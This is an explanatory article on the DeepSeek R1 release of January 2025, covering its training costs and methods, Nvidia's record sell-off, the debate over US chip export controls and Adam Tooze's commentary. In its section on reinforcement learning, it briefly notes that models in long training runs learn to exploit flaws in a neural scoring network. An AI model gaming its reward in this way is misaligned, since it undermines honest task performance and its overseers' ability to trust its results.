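# Adam Tooze on the DeepSeek Shock of January 2025

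## What DeepSeek released, how markets reacted and what Tooze published

Adam Tooze is an economic historian at Columbia University who wrote *Crashed* (2018), a history of the 2008 financial crisis and its long aftermath. He publishes much of his commentary on current events in his newsletter, *Chartbook*, and on *Ones and Tooze*, a podcast from the magazine Foreign Policy, where he is the economics columnist. *Chartbook* combines long numbered essays with frequent round-ups of links and short extracts under the heading Top Links. Each week on the podcast, Tooze and Cameron Abadi, the magazine's deputy editor, discuss two data points, one from the headlines and one on almost any subject, such as canned fish or the pencil.

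In late January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model, and a US-listed company then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any such company up to then. The episode combined a financial shock with the rivalry between the United States and China, both regular subjects of Tooze's. People have since argued about whether US controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, had failed, and whether cheaper AI undermined the case for spending so heavily on data centres.

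### The two models and the sell-off

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model of the kind that runs ChatGPT, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3 and works through a problem in written steps before answering. Both models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published the billions of trained numbers that determine each model's output, so anyone with enough hardware can run or adapt them. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

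R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the best-known American reasoning model of the time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. OpenAI's model did better on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and much better on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). These are the developer's own figures, but users also rated R1 highly. By 24 January it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

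Investors reacted on Monday 27 January, when shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, fell 17%. Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025) describes this as a record loss for a US-listed company. *Will China's DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) puts the loss at $589 billion, which implies that Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion the previous Friday. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for Silicon Valley.

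At the time, the AI journalist Tim Lee, quoted in Aussienomics' *AI's Sputnik moment*, found it hard to explain why Wall Street had taken a week to react. Investors' reasons for selling are still disputed, but new information about training costs was probably not among them. The figure in circulation, roughly $6 million, was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it in December. The company did not disclose R1's cost until September 2025. Accounts of the episode often confuse the two models. Stokel-Walker, for instance, dates R1 to the end of 2024, which is when V3 came out.

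### Why V3 was cheap to train

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter for every token, so the computation needed to train it on the same text grows in proportion to its size. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one in eighteen, for each token.

A mixture-of-experts design makes this possible. Large parts of the network are divided into many small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In V3, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes it, the router activates 8 of 256 experts, alongside shared experts that process every token. This gave DeepSeek the capacity of a very large network with roughly the computation per token of a much smaller one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek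 R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) compares the experts to smaller models that specialise in areas such as maths or coding. The comparison is only approximate, because the router selects experts separately for each token and their specialities need not match such subjects.

If the router in a mixture-of-experts model keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which makes the model somewhat worse when the penalty is large. DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

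DeepSeek also relied on engineering to make V3 more efficient. It did part of the arithmetic in a compact 8-bit number format, which saves memory and time, and wrote scheduling software that overlapped calculation with the traffic between chips, so that the chips spent less time waiting for data. Few of the main ideas were new. Google had used mixtures of experts for translation in 2020, the French company Mistral had released one in late 2023, and DeepSeek had tried out V3's main components in its V2 model in May 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* concludes that the architecture, at least, was not a sudden breakthrough, though it acknowledges the benefit of hindsight.

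The famous cost figure of $5.576 million comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which measures training in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had built to comply with the 2022 export rules and that Washington barred from sale to China in October 2023. Each trillion tokens of text took this cluster 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, so the main run of 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.664 million. Extending the model to longer documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning 5,000. The total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each.

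Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* recalculates the cost of the main training run as about $5.3 million. The calculation uses DeepSeek's own inputs, so it confirms only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

The sum covers only the rent on the chips for the final, successful run. DeepSeek notes, in the same paragraph of its report as the total, that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. During the final tuning, DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning patterns from a model of the R1 series, so some version of R1 already existed inside the company, and the 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage can hardly include the work of making it.

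Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. In *AI #102*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the $6 million number highly misleading and blamed it for much of the bad commentary of those weeks. The number is accurate for what DeepSeek said it covered, but comparing it with another company's whole research budget is misleading.

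### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make similar answers more likely. DeepSeek first applied this method to V3 before its final tuning, skipping the usual preliminary step of training on worked examples. This produced an experimental model, R1-Zero.

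The procedure is simple enough to follow by hand. For each question the software drew 16 answers from the model. The questions had checkable solutions, such as a maths problem with a known result or a programming task with a set of tests. An answer earned reward for being correct and for setting out its reasoning and conclusion in the required format, while the content of the reasoning earned nothing either way. The software then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

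$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is an answer's reward and *A* is its "advantage", which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, ignoring format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from them. Two other terms in the formula keep each adjustment small and keep the model close to a reference copy of itself.

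Scoring answers within a group takes less computing because older methods need a second model to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek also did not use a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems, because it found that models in long training runs learn to exploit flaws in the scoring network.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts, which the reward did not specify. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. Part of the late improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

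R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to help build about 800,000 training examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and trained on those. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

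The cost of training R1 became public on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek again assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
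| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Developing R1 from V3 added about 5% to the cost, bringing the combined total to $5.9 million. A headline figure of $300,000 for R1 excludes the cost of V3, as well as preparatory experiments on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on a different Nvidia chip, the A100.

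Press reports in January suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which could have saved it a good deal of computing. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that V3's training text, which came from the web, would contain AI-generated material. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method probably works without such copying.

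### What Tooze published in January and February 2025

There is no known comment by Tooze on R1 or on Nvidia's fall from the five weeks between 24 January and 28 February 2025. His podcast appeared every Friday in that period, and none of the episode descriptions mentions DeepSeek. The descriptions below come from Foreign Policy's *Ones and Tooze* listings and, for two episodes, from Metacast's *Trump's First Week* (2025) and *Tariff Man 2.0* (2025).

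| Date (2025) | Episode | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Trump's First Week | The inauguration, the technology billionaires who attended it, the first executive orders |
| 31 January | The Worldview of Elon Musk | Musk's beliefs and his role in the Trump administration |
| 7 February | Tariff Man 2.0 | The new 10% tariff on Chinese goods |
| 14 February | How Scary Is DOGE? | Musk's team and the Treasury payment system; coffee prices |
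| 21 February | Ukraine and Germany | The US turn against Ukraine; the German elections |
| 28 February | Trump's 'Gold Card' Path to Citizenship | Selling residence to the rich; brutalist architecture |

The 31 January episode came four days after the sell-off, but according to its description the hosts spent all of it on Musk. The descriptions are only a few sentences long and could leave out a passing remark, so DeepSeek may have come up in any of these conversations.

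The newsletter is harder to date. Tooze's *Top Links 680 US household's have bet big on equities* (2025) is dated 17 March 2025, and Top Links 1222 came out in mid-September 2026, a rate of almost exactly one issue a day. At that rate, *Top Links 635 The rebalancing of global industrial production* would have come out around 31 January and *Top Links 639 Buybacks over investment in the US military-industrial complex* around 4 February. Their headlines cover topics such as container shipping, Czech reserves and the Indian economy, and don't mention DeepSeek. Headlines are weak evidence of what an issue covered, because each issue gathers many items and Tooze reserves some issues for paying subscribers.

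Tooze's overall judgement of the January shock is unknown, and it would be a mistake to infer it from his later writing. The only known text in which he discusses DeepSeek directly, Chartbook 385, dates from 16 May 2025, almost four months after R1's release, and does not mention chips, Nvidia or the cost of AI.

### Chartbook 385: Mao, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The essay grew out of Tooze's use of ChatGPT to study Mandarin. In *Red AI*, he describes himself as very new to AI and bored with the standard course material. He wanted to try the *Little Red Book*, the collection of Mao Zedong's quotations, which some foreign students used as a textbook in the 1970s. He gave ChatGPT a 1948 passage in which Mao argues that a revolution needs a revolutionary party, and asked for pinyin (Chinese in Roman letters) and an English translation.

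ChatGPT supplied both, and each reply ended with an offer to do more. Tooze accepted a grammatical breakdown, then a set of reusable sentence patterns, then fill-in templates with slots for a goal, an enemy and the enemy's "running dogs". He then made his own requests, first for a slogan about the need for change in present-day China, then for one about the United States. ChatGPT wrote both and offered short slogans, a manifesto and posters for the American case. The manifesto called for an alliance of workers, minorities, students and progressive intellectuals to overthrow "capitalist hegemony". The exchange took less than an hour.

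Tooze found the experience dizzying. He had wondered for several years what AI would do to political language, and he took this as confirmation that a machine can reproduce any way of speaking that follows a formula, stated or unstated, as he had expected. The evidence is weaker than his excitement suggests. Mao's slogans are an easy test because, as Tooze points out, they are about as formulaic as political prose gets. He was also judging the Chinese text as a beginner in the language.

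He then gave DeepSeek the translation task. It briefly displayed the pinyin and the English, then replaced them with a reply in Chinese, in which it wrote that it could not answer for the moment and suggested changing the subject. Tooze asked DeepSeek to translate that reply. It did so after 20 seconds of visible reasoning, in English that he thought rather more eloquent than ChatGPT's. He concluded that DeepSeek is a wonderful tool for learning a language, but that students cannot use it on one of the most basic texts of Chinese Communism.

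The essay's subtitle contrasts ChatGPT generating a revolutionary programme with DeepSeek refusing to "go there", which overstates the difference the test showed. Tooze never asked DeepSeek for a programme. It withdrew a translation, which had been only the first step in his exchange with ChatGPT. He reports only one attempt, on one subject and one evening. DeepSeek might not have withdrawn a translation of another passage, or of the same one a day later.

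The vanishing text is the most informative detail because it suggests that a filter on the company's online service removed the answer after the model had started to produce it. DeepSeek's model evidently could translate Mao, since it had begun to do so. Because the weights are open, someone with the hardware could give the same passage to a copy running outside that service and see whether the translation stays on the screen. Tooze did not try this, so his evening with DeepSeek does not show which restrictions the company built into the model and which it applies on its own website.

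## Had US chip export controls failed?

In Washington, the debate about DeepSeek focused on American chip controls rather than Chinese restrictions. Some analysts concluded that the controls had failed or had even helped DeepSeek, while others thought they had barely begun to work. Tooze had objected to the policy before R1 existed, and his objection does not depend on which group is right.

### The rules and the H800 gap

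The first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, notably Huawei, and the Biden administration greatly widened the restrictions, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts. In 2022 officials told Nvidia and AMD to stop supplying certain high-end chips to Chinese buyers. On 7 October they issued 139 pages of rules requiring exporters to get a licence before sending China advanced chips, the designs for them or the machines that make them. New Left Review's *Circuits of War* likened this to the declaration of a world war. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies with military uses. ISDP (2023), a Stockholm think tank, saw a bigger change in Washington's aim, from outpacing China to suppressing its advances.

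The US export controls left a gap because they covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculates and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the links on its best chip, the H100, without reducing the speed of AI calculation. It could legally sell the H800 to China.

| Nvidia chip | Speed of AI calculation | Link to other chips | Sale to China |
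|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Baseline | 900 GB per second | Illegal since 2022 |
| H800 | Same as H100 | 400 GB per second | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 6.7 times slower | 900 GB per second | Legal until April 2025, resumed that summer |

The Commerce Department noticed the mistake about a month after publishing the rules but didn't correct it until October 2023, according to The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (February 2025). The revised rules dropped the limit on links between chips and instead restricted chips based on their computing performance. Nvidia responded with the much slower H20.

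The Wire China argues that DeepSeek would have had a harder time training V3 if Commerce had acted sooner. Training V3 took about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. If only calculation speed mattered, DeepSeek would have needed more than a year with the same number of H20s, or about 13,700 H20s to finish in 57 days. This probably overstates the handicap, since the H20 has fast links and plenty of memory. Earlier action would have made V3 slower and more expensive to train, but a company with enough money could still have trained it.

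### The case that the controls backfired

Two days after the sell-off, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls had pushed Chinese engineers to be more efficient. They couldn't solve problems by adding hardware, so they looked for training methods that needed less of it, while American companies with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly. Villasenor thinks China will inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips too, and will then have both that capacity and the efficient methods. The controls also had two older weaknesses, a black market in chips and the possibility of renting computing power in another country. Villasenor advised the US to outcompete China by investing at home, because export controls also cost American companies sales abroad.

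A similar argument applies to the machines that make chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, pointed out that before October 2022 Chinese chipmakers could buy the best American, Japanese and Dutch tools, which held back Chinese toolmakers to some degree. The controls then gave those toolmakers a captive market. Hale (2026) reports a similar conclusion about the wider supply chain in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

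The details of V3 partly support Villasenor. DeepSeek's software overlapped calculation with traffic between chips, which made up for the chip-to-chip connections that Nvidia had weakened in the H800. But V3's mixture-of-experts design built on work by Google and Mistral, neither of which faced a chip embargo. Scarcity may well have produced good ideas in China, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them on far larger clusters.

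### The case that they had barely begun to work

Matt Sheehan and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, discussed the shock on 28 January in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025). Sheehan agrees that DeepSeek's efficiency was probably a side effect of the controls, but Winter-Levy thinks the controls "almost certainly" still mattered.

Part of the reason is that DeepSeek had acquired most of its training chips while selling them to China was legal, and Nvidia's latest generation had only recently begun to reach American data centres. Winter-Levy therefore thought the gap might reopen. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, likewise date the real restrictions from October 2023 and say it is too early to conclude that the controls have failed.

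Winter-Levy's other reason is that training is only one use for chips. A company with more of them can also run more experiments, generate more training data and serve more people. DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle. R1 cast doubt on what Winter-Levy calls the most optimistic theory of the controls, that they could stop China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more realistic theory that they could slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces.

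Others used DeepSeek to argue for stricter rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) calls the claim that the controls were futile shortsighted. According to ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that strong controls could give the United States an edge. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from such controls, reasoned that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so whoever has more chips stays ahead.

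Analysts could take the controls seriously and still rate DeepSeek highly. Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department, based his 2025 testimony to Congress on CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which describes DeepSeek as China's top frontier laboratory.

The timing argument was reasonable in January 2025, but its defenders could repeat it after every Chinese success unless they set a date by which the gap should have opened. By the end of 2026, three years had passed since the October 2023 rules, which is long enough for a fair test.

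### Tooze's objection to holding China back

The controls raise three separate questions: whether they slow Chinese AI, whether slowing China is a legitimate aim, and whether the United States can do so for long. Tooze's known writing on the policy predates R1 and is mostly about legitimacy.

In an early 2024 Financial Times column, which New Kontinent republished, Tooze discussed the "small yard". Washington meant the phrase to be reassuring, but its practical meaning depends on how much Washington decides to restrict. Tooze also discussed an essay by Daleep Singh, who was about to return to the White House as a deputy national security adviser. Singh had conceded that economic coercion offered no obvious "knockout blow" against China without severe collateral damage. He proposed instead to attract non-aligned countries with benefits and gradually isolate China before any conflict. Tooze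 objected that this makes a future war the final measure of American strategy, and he was not surprised that much of the world distrusted a coalition whose leaders mused about knockout blows.

Tooze (2024) went further that October in a Guardian essay, *Facing war in the Middle East and Ukraine, the US looks feeble*, treating the United States as a revisionist power, one that wants to overturn the status quo or change the course of events. As evidence, he wrote that Washington had tried to stop China's technological development and had pressured allies such as the Dutch, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. He judged Biden at least as aggressive as Trump towards China's rise, and called Biden's economic policy "Maga for thinking people".

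*The crisis whisperer*, a Guardian profile (Baird, 2026), quotes Tooze's sharpest statement of the charge. In late 2024, he described Biden, no less than Trump, as determined to ensure "that China is held back and the US preserves its decisive edge". The quotation may come from his essay "Great Power Politics" in the London Review of Books, *Vol. 46 No. 21* (2024).

Baird also describes a panel in Brussels ten days after Trump's second inauguration, about three days after Nvidia's fall. Tooze told former Biden officials there that they had failed in their central mission of preventing a second Trump administration and had hastened the collapse of the order they were mourning. Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, replied, "Where are your scars, Adam?" Baird's account of the exchange does not mention DeepSeek.

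None of this is a judgement on whether chip controls work. Tooze called Singh's admission telling, which suggests he doubted that Washington could hold China back without unacceptable consequences, but he did not develop the point in relation to chips. So R1 neither vindicates nor refutes him. If anything, his objection would be stronger if the controls worked well, because they would then do more to hold China back.

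The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers the best reply on motive. It says Biden's officials accepted that China and its Communist Party were permanent and that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic damage. They wanted "competitive coexistence", in which the United States kept its advantages and avoided war. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* provides supporting evidence. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as mere "speed bumps". Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under Raimondo, remembers the White House pushing to restrict more items while the Commerce Department wanted a more tailored approach. Washington evidently had more than one purpose, though Tooze writes as if it had only one.

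Still, this reply answers a stronger charge than the one he made. A government can accept China as a permanent rival and also try to keep it years behind in AI. The Carnegie Endowment's phrase "preserving U.S. advantages" is very close to Tooze's "decisive edge". In 2022 Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) takes its title from that phrase. Export controls aim to widen a lead by slowing the follower rather than by speeding up the leader. Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.-China Relations* draws a related distinction between healthy competition, which leaves the loser able to come back for a rematch, and exclusion, which does not.

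Defenders would do better to concede that the policy holds China back and argue that it is justified for chips with military uses, since no country owes a military rival the hardware for its weapons. Tooze's objection to judging strategy by a future war does not fully rebut this serious argument. His objection to pressuring allies is easier to accept. Klumpp and Hensing, who take American security seriously as a goal, also conclude that voluntary cooperation among allies would serve it best.

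### What happened to the rules

Winter-Levy did not expect Trump to respond to DeepSeek by letting China buy more advanced American chips. During 2025 the US government both tightened and loosened its controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the AI diffusion framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days and which capped chip sales to most of the world. Trump's officials dropped it in May 2025. They also stopped sales of the H20 in April and then allowed them again, which angered many security specialists, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The government had agreed to license a better chip than the H800, which it had banned two years earlier.

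Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power available to China remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s, with 2.8 million forecast by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is almost 500 times the size of the cluster that trained V3.

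Just after that forecast, in November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Villasenor had pointed out the remote-access weakness in January 2025, almost two years before the rule.

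### Three goals, three verdicts

If the goal was to stop China from training excellent models, the controls failed, and R1 was good evidence of it. In early December 2026, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight field on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Chinese models still trail the best American ones, possibly by up to nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Ahmed attributes the gap to export controls, a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output), and China's still-maturing chip technology, so export controls alone don't explain it.

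The controls look much more successful if the goal was to limit how much AI China can build and run. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that it will remain far behind until at least 2028 and attributes Huawei's lag in chips to export controls. Two sites are weak evidence of national totals, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance and finds that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. This supports Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls were working, over Nvidia's Jensen Huang,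 who claimed that China was "nanoseconds behind".

DeepSeek's users have noticed a shortage too. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that in November 2026 the company cut off long conversations and capped daily use for free users to save scarce computing power. This is weak evidence by itself, because American companies also ration free users, but it fits Winter-Levy's point that serving a large public takes far more chips than training one impressive model.

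A third goal, which Huang favours, is to keep China dependent on American chips. On this goal, the evidence is against the controls. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. That traffic is inference, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training the largest models, but it does show a leading Chinese laboratory moving everyday work to domestic hardware, as Villasenor and Triolo would have predicted.

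These goals conflict, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how the trade-off might develop. It compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with access through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
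| Strict enforcement, no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the larger advantage in every column. But if strictness itself makes Chinese production grow quickly, as the backfire argument implies, and a looser policy would leave it growing slowly, then the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would only have kept the gap wider for a few years. Whether those years matter depends on a dispute that Rhodium Group puts at the centre of the current debate. Anthropic and its allies think that AI able to build its own successors may soon give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang and others expect AI's effects to arrive gradually.

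## Did cheaper AI undermine the investment boom?

On 27 January 2025, investors were more worried about how many chips anyone would need than about which country could get them. Nvidia's value depended on the expectation that AI companies would buy more chips every year, and DeepSeek gave shareholders a reason to doubt that they would.

### Overbuilding or rebound?

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 chips. Timothy Lee noted in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* that industry insiders put the largest Llama 3.1 model at around 30 million GPU-hours, more than ten times the total for DeepSeek's V3. Lee did not think Llama was obviously better. If American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods, they might not need all the data centres they were building. The economist Amar Bhide (2025) wrote that month that models that used fewer resources could reduce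 demand for data centres or shift their capacity to more economically sensible uses.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view, posting "Jevons paradox strikes again!", according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*. The English economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. This is called the rebound effect, in which total use of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. Nadella was not a neutral judge, since Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres.

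A rebound in demand raises total spending only if it more than offsets the fall in price. Suppose an AI answer costs 10 cents and customers buy a million a day, for $100,000. If the price falls to 1 cent, they must buy more than 10 million a day for spending to rise.

| Growth in use | Answers a day | Spending a day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 million | $50,000 | Spending halves |
| 10 times | 10 million | $100,000 | No change |
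| 20 times | 20 million | $200,000 | Spending doubles |

Economists summarise this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If use grows in proportion to $p^{-\varepsilon}$, where *p* is the price, spending rises after a price cut only when ε is above 1. Fivefold growth after a tenfold cut implies an elasticity of about 0.7, and twentyfold growth about 1.3. In January 2025 nobody knew the elasticity for AI, and nobody could infer it from Jevons's example of coal.

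The table also applies to demand for chips, but only if the price fell because each answer needed a tenth of the computing. If the seller accepted a smaller profit instead, each answer takes as much computing as before, so fivefold growth in use needs five times the chips while the seller's revenue halves. DeepSeek threatened margins as well as chip orders, because it planned to charge less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its Claude model. The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued in February 2025 that DeepSeek had made it harder for American AI companies to earn profits. That is a separate problem from weak demand for computing, so Nvidia could do well out of cheap AI while the companies selling AI did badly.

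Lee expected a strong rebound. Computing had become vastly cheaper over 60 years, and Intel and Nvidia had grown because people wanted so much more of it. Reasoning models such as R1 were another reason to expect a rebound, since they give better answers when they generate more text before replying. A customer could spend the savings on longer reasoning.

### Did DeepSeek cause the fall at all?

Lee also doubted that DeepSeek caused the sell-off, because it had trained its models on Nvidia's chips and R1 had already been public for a week. Lee thought it more likely that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures Nvidia's products, but admitted that this was unproven. Trump announced the plan later that day, and neither Nvidia's nor TSMC's shares fell sharply again, as they might have if the news had been a surprise.

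The sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app is a simpler explanation for the delay. DeepSeek had interested specialists since the holidays, but Wall Street began to take notice only that weekend, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. Lee's own article mentions that more than a million people downloaded the app over the weekend, and that it overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app. Even a fund manager who had never read a technical report could hardly have missed that. One of Lee's readers replied that the use of older Nvidia hardware was itself the bad news, because it made the newest chips look overpriced.

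The pattern of losses also counts against the tariff theory. TSMC fell 12% and Nvidia 17%, but AMD, whose chips TSMC also makes, fell only 6%. Constellation Energy, an electricity producer with a contract to supply Microsoft's data centres, lost about a fifth of its value. A tariff on Taiwanese chips does not explain that loss, but fear that companies would build fewer data centres does. The tariff threat may have added to the selling, but DeepSeek is the better explanation for most of it. However, Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, already doubted that evening that the sellers had judged DeepSeek correctly.

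### Tooze on the build-out

Tooze's numbered essays from the weeks around the sell-off covered other subjects: offshore dollars and cryptocurrency on 25 January, the destruction of universities in war on 28 January, and bullying as a form of power on 7 February. On the day Nvidia fell, his links issue led with the history of turnover in the American labour market.

However, Tooze was already writing about the financial risks of AI before DeepSeek released R1. A links issue in November 2024 covered loans secured on Nvidia chips. In an earlier issue, *AI as systemic financial risk*, he began by asking when the market's obsession with AI stops being a good-news technology story and becomes a danger to the financial system.

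The podcast turned to AI on 19 September 2025, in the first of three discussions over three weeks. Foreign Policy describes the subject of that first discussion as the broad effects of AI on the economy and politics. Four days later, Tooze gave the fullest statement of his view in Chartbook 410, *Malign coincidence*, where he tries to explain why the largest technology companies had befriended Trump. He considers ideology and greed too weak a motive and looks instead to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

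Tooze argues that these companies think in months and quarters because they believe the race to build AI will settle the future within a few years. Trump's movement is also trying to make its changes permanent before 2028. Damage to American institutions, trade or immigration would hurt business in the medium term, but neither side is thinking that far ahead. The companies want Washington to stay out of their way, and Trump wants a boom, especially after his tariffs frightened the markets that spring. Tooze calls the alliance a coincidence because he thinks neither side fundamentally needs the other.

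Tooze mentions DeepSeek twice in the essay, both times in passing. He first lists it among the pressures on the hyperscalers, which face rivals at home and an opaque threat from China ("remember deepseek") and so have no time for anything but building. Near the end, he asks what would happen if the boom were hype, or if "a new deepseek threat" appeared. He treats cheap Chinese AI as both a spur to investment and a danger to it. It can be both, because a company that fears a cheap rival may build faster to stay ahead, and if all its competitors do the same, each may earn less on what it builds. Tooze does not work this out, though it would have connected the political urgency he describes to the economics of the January shock.

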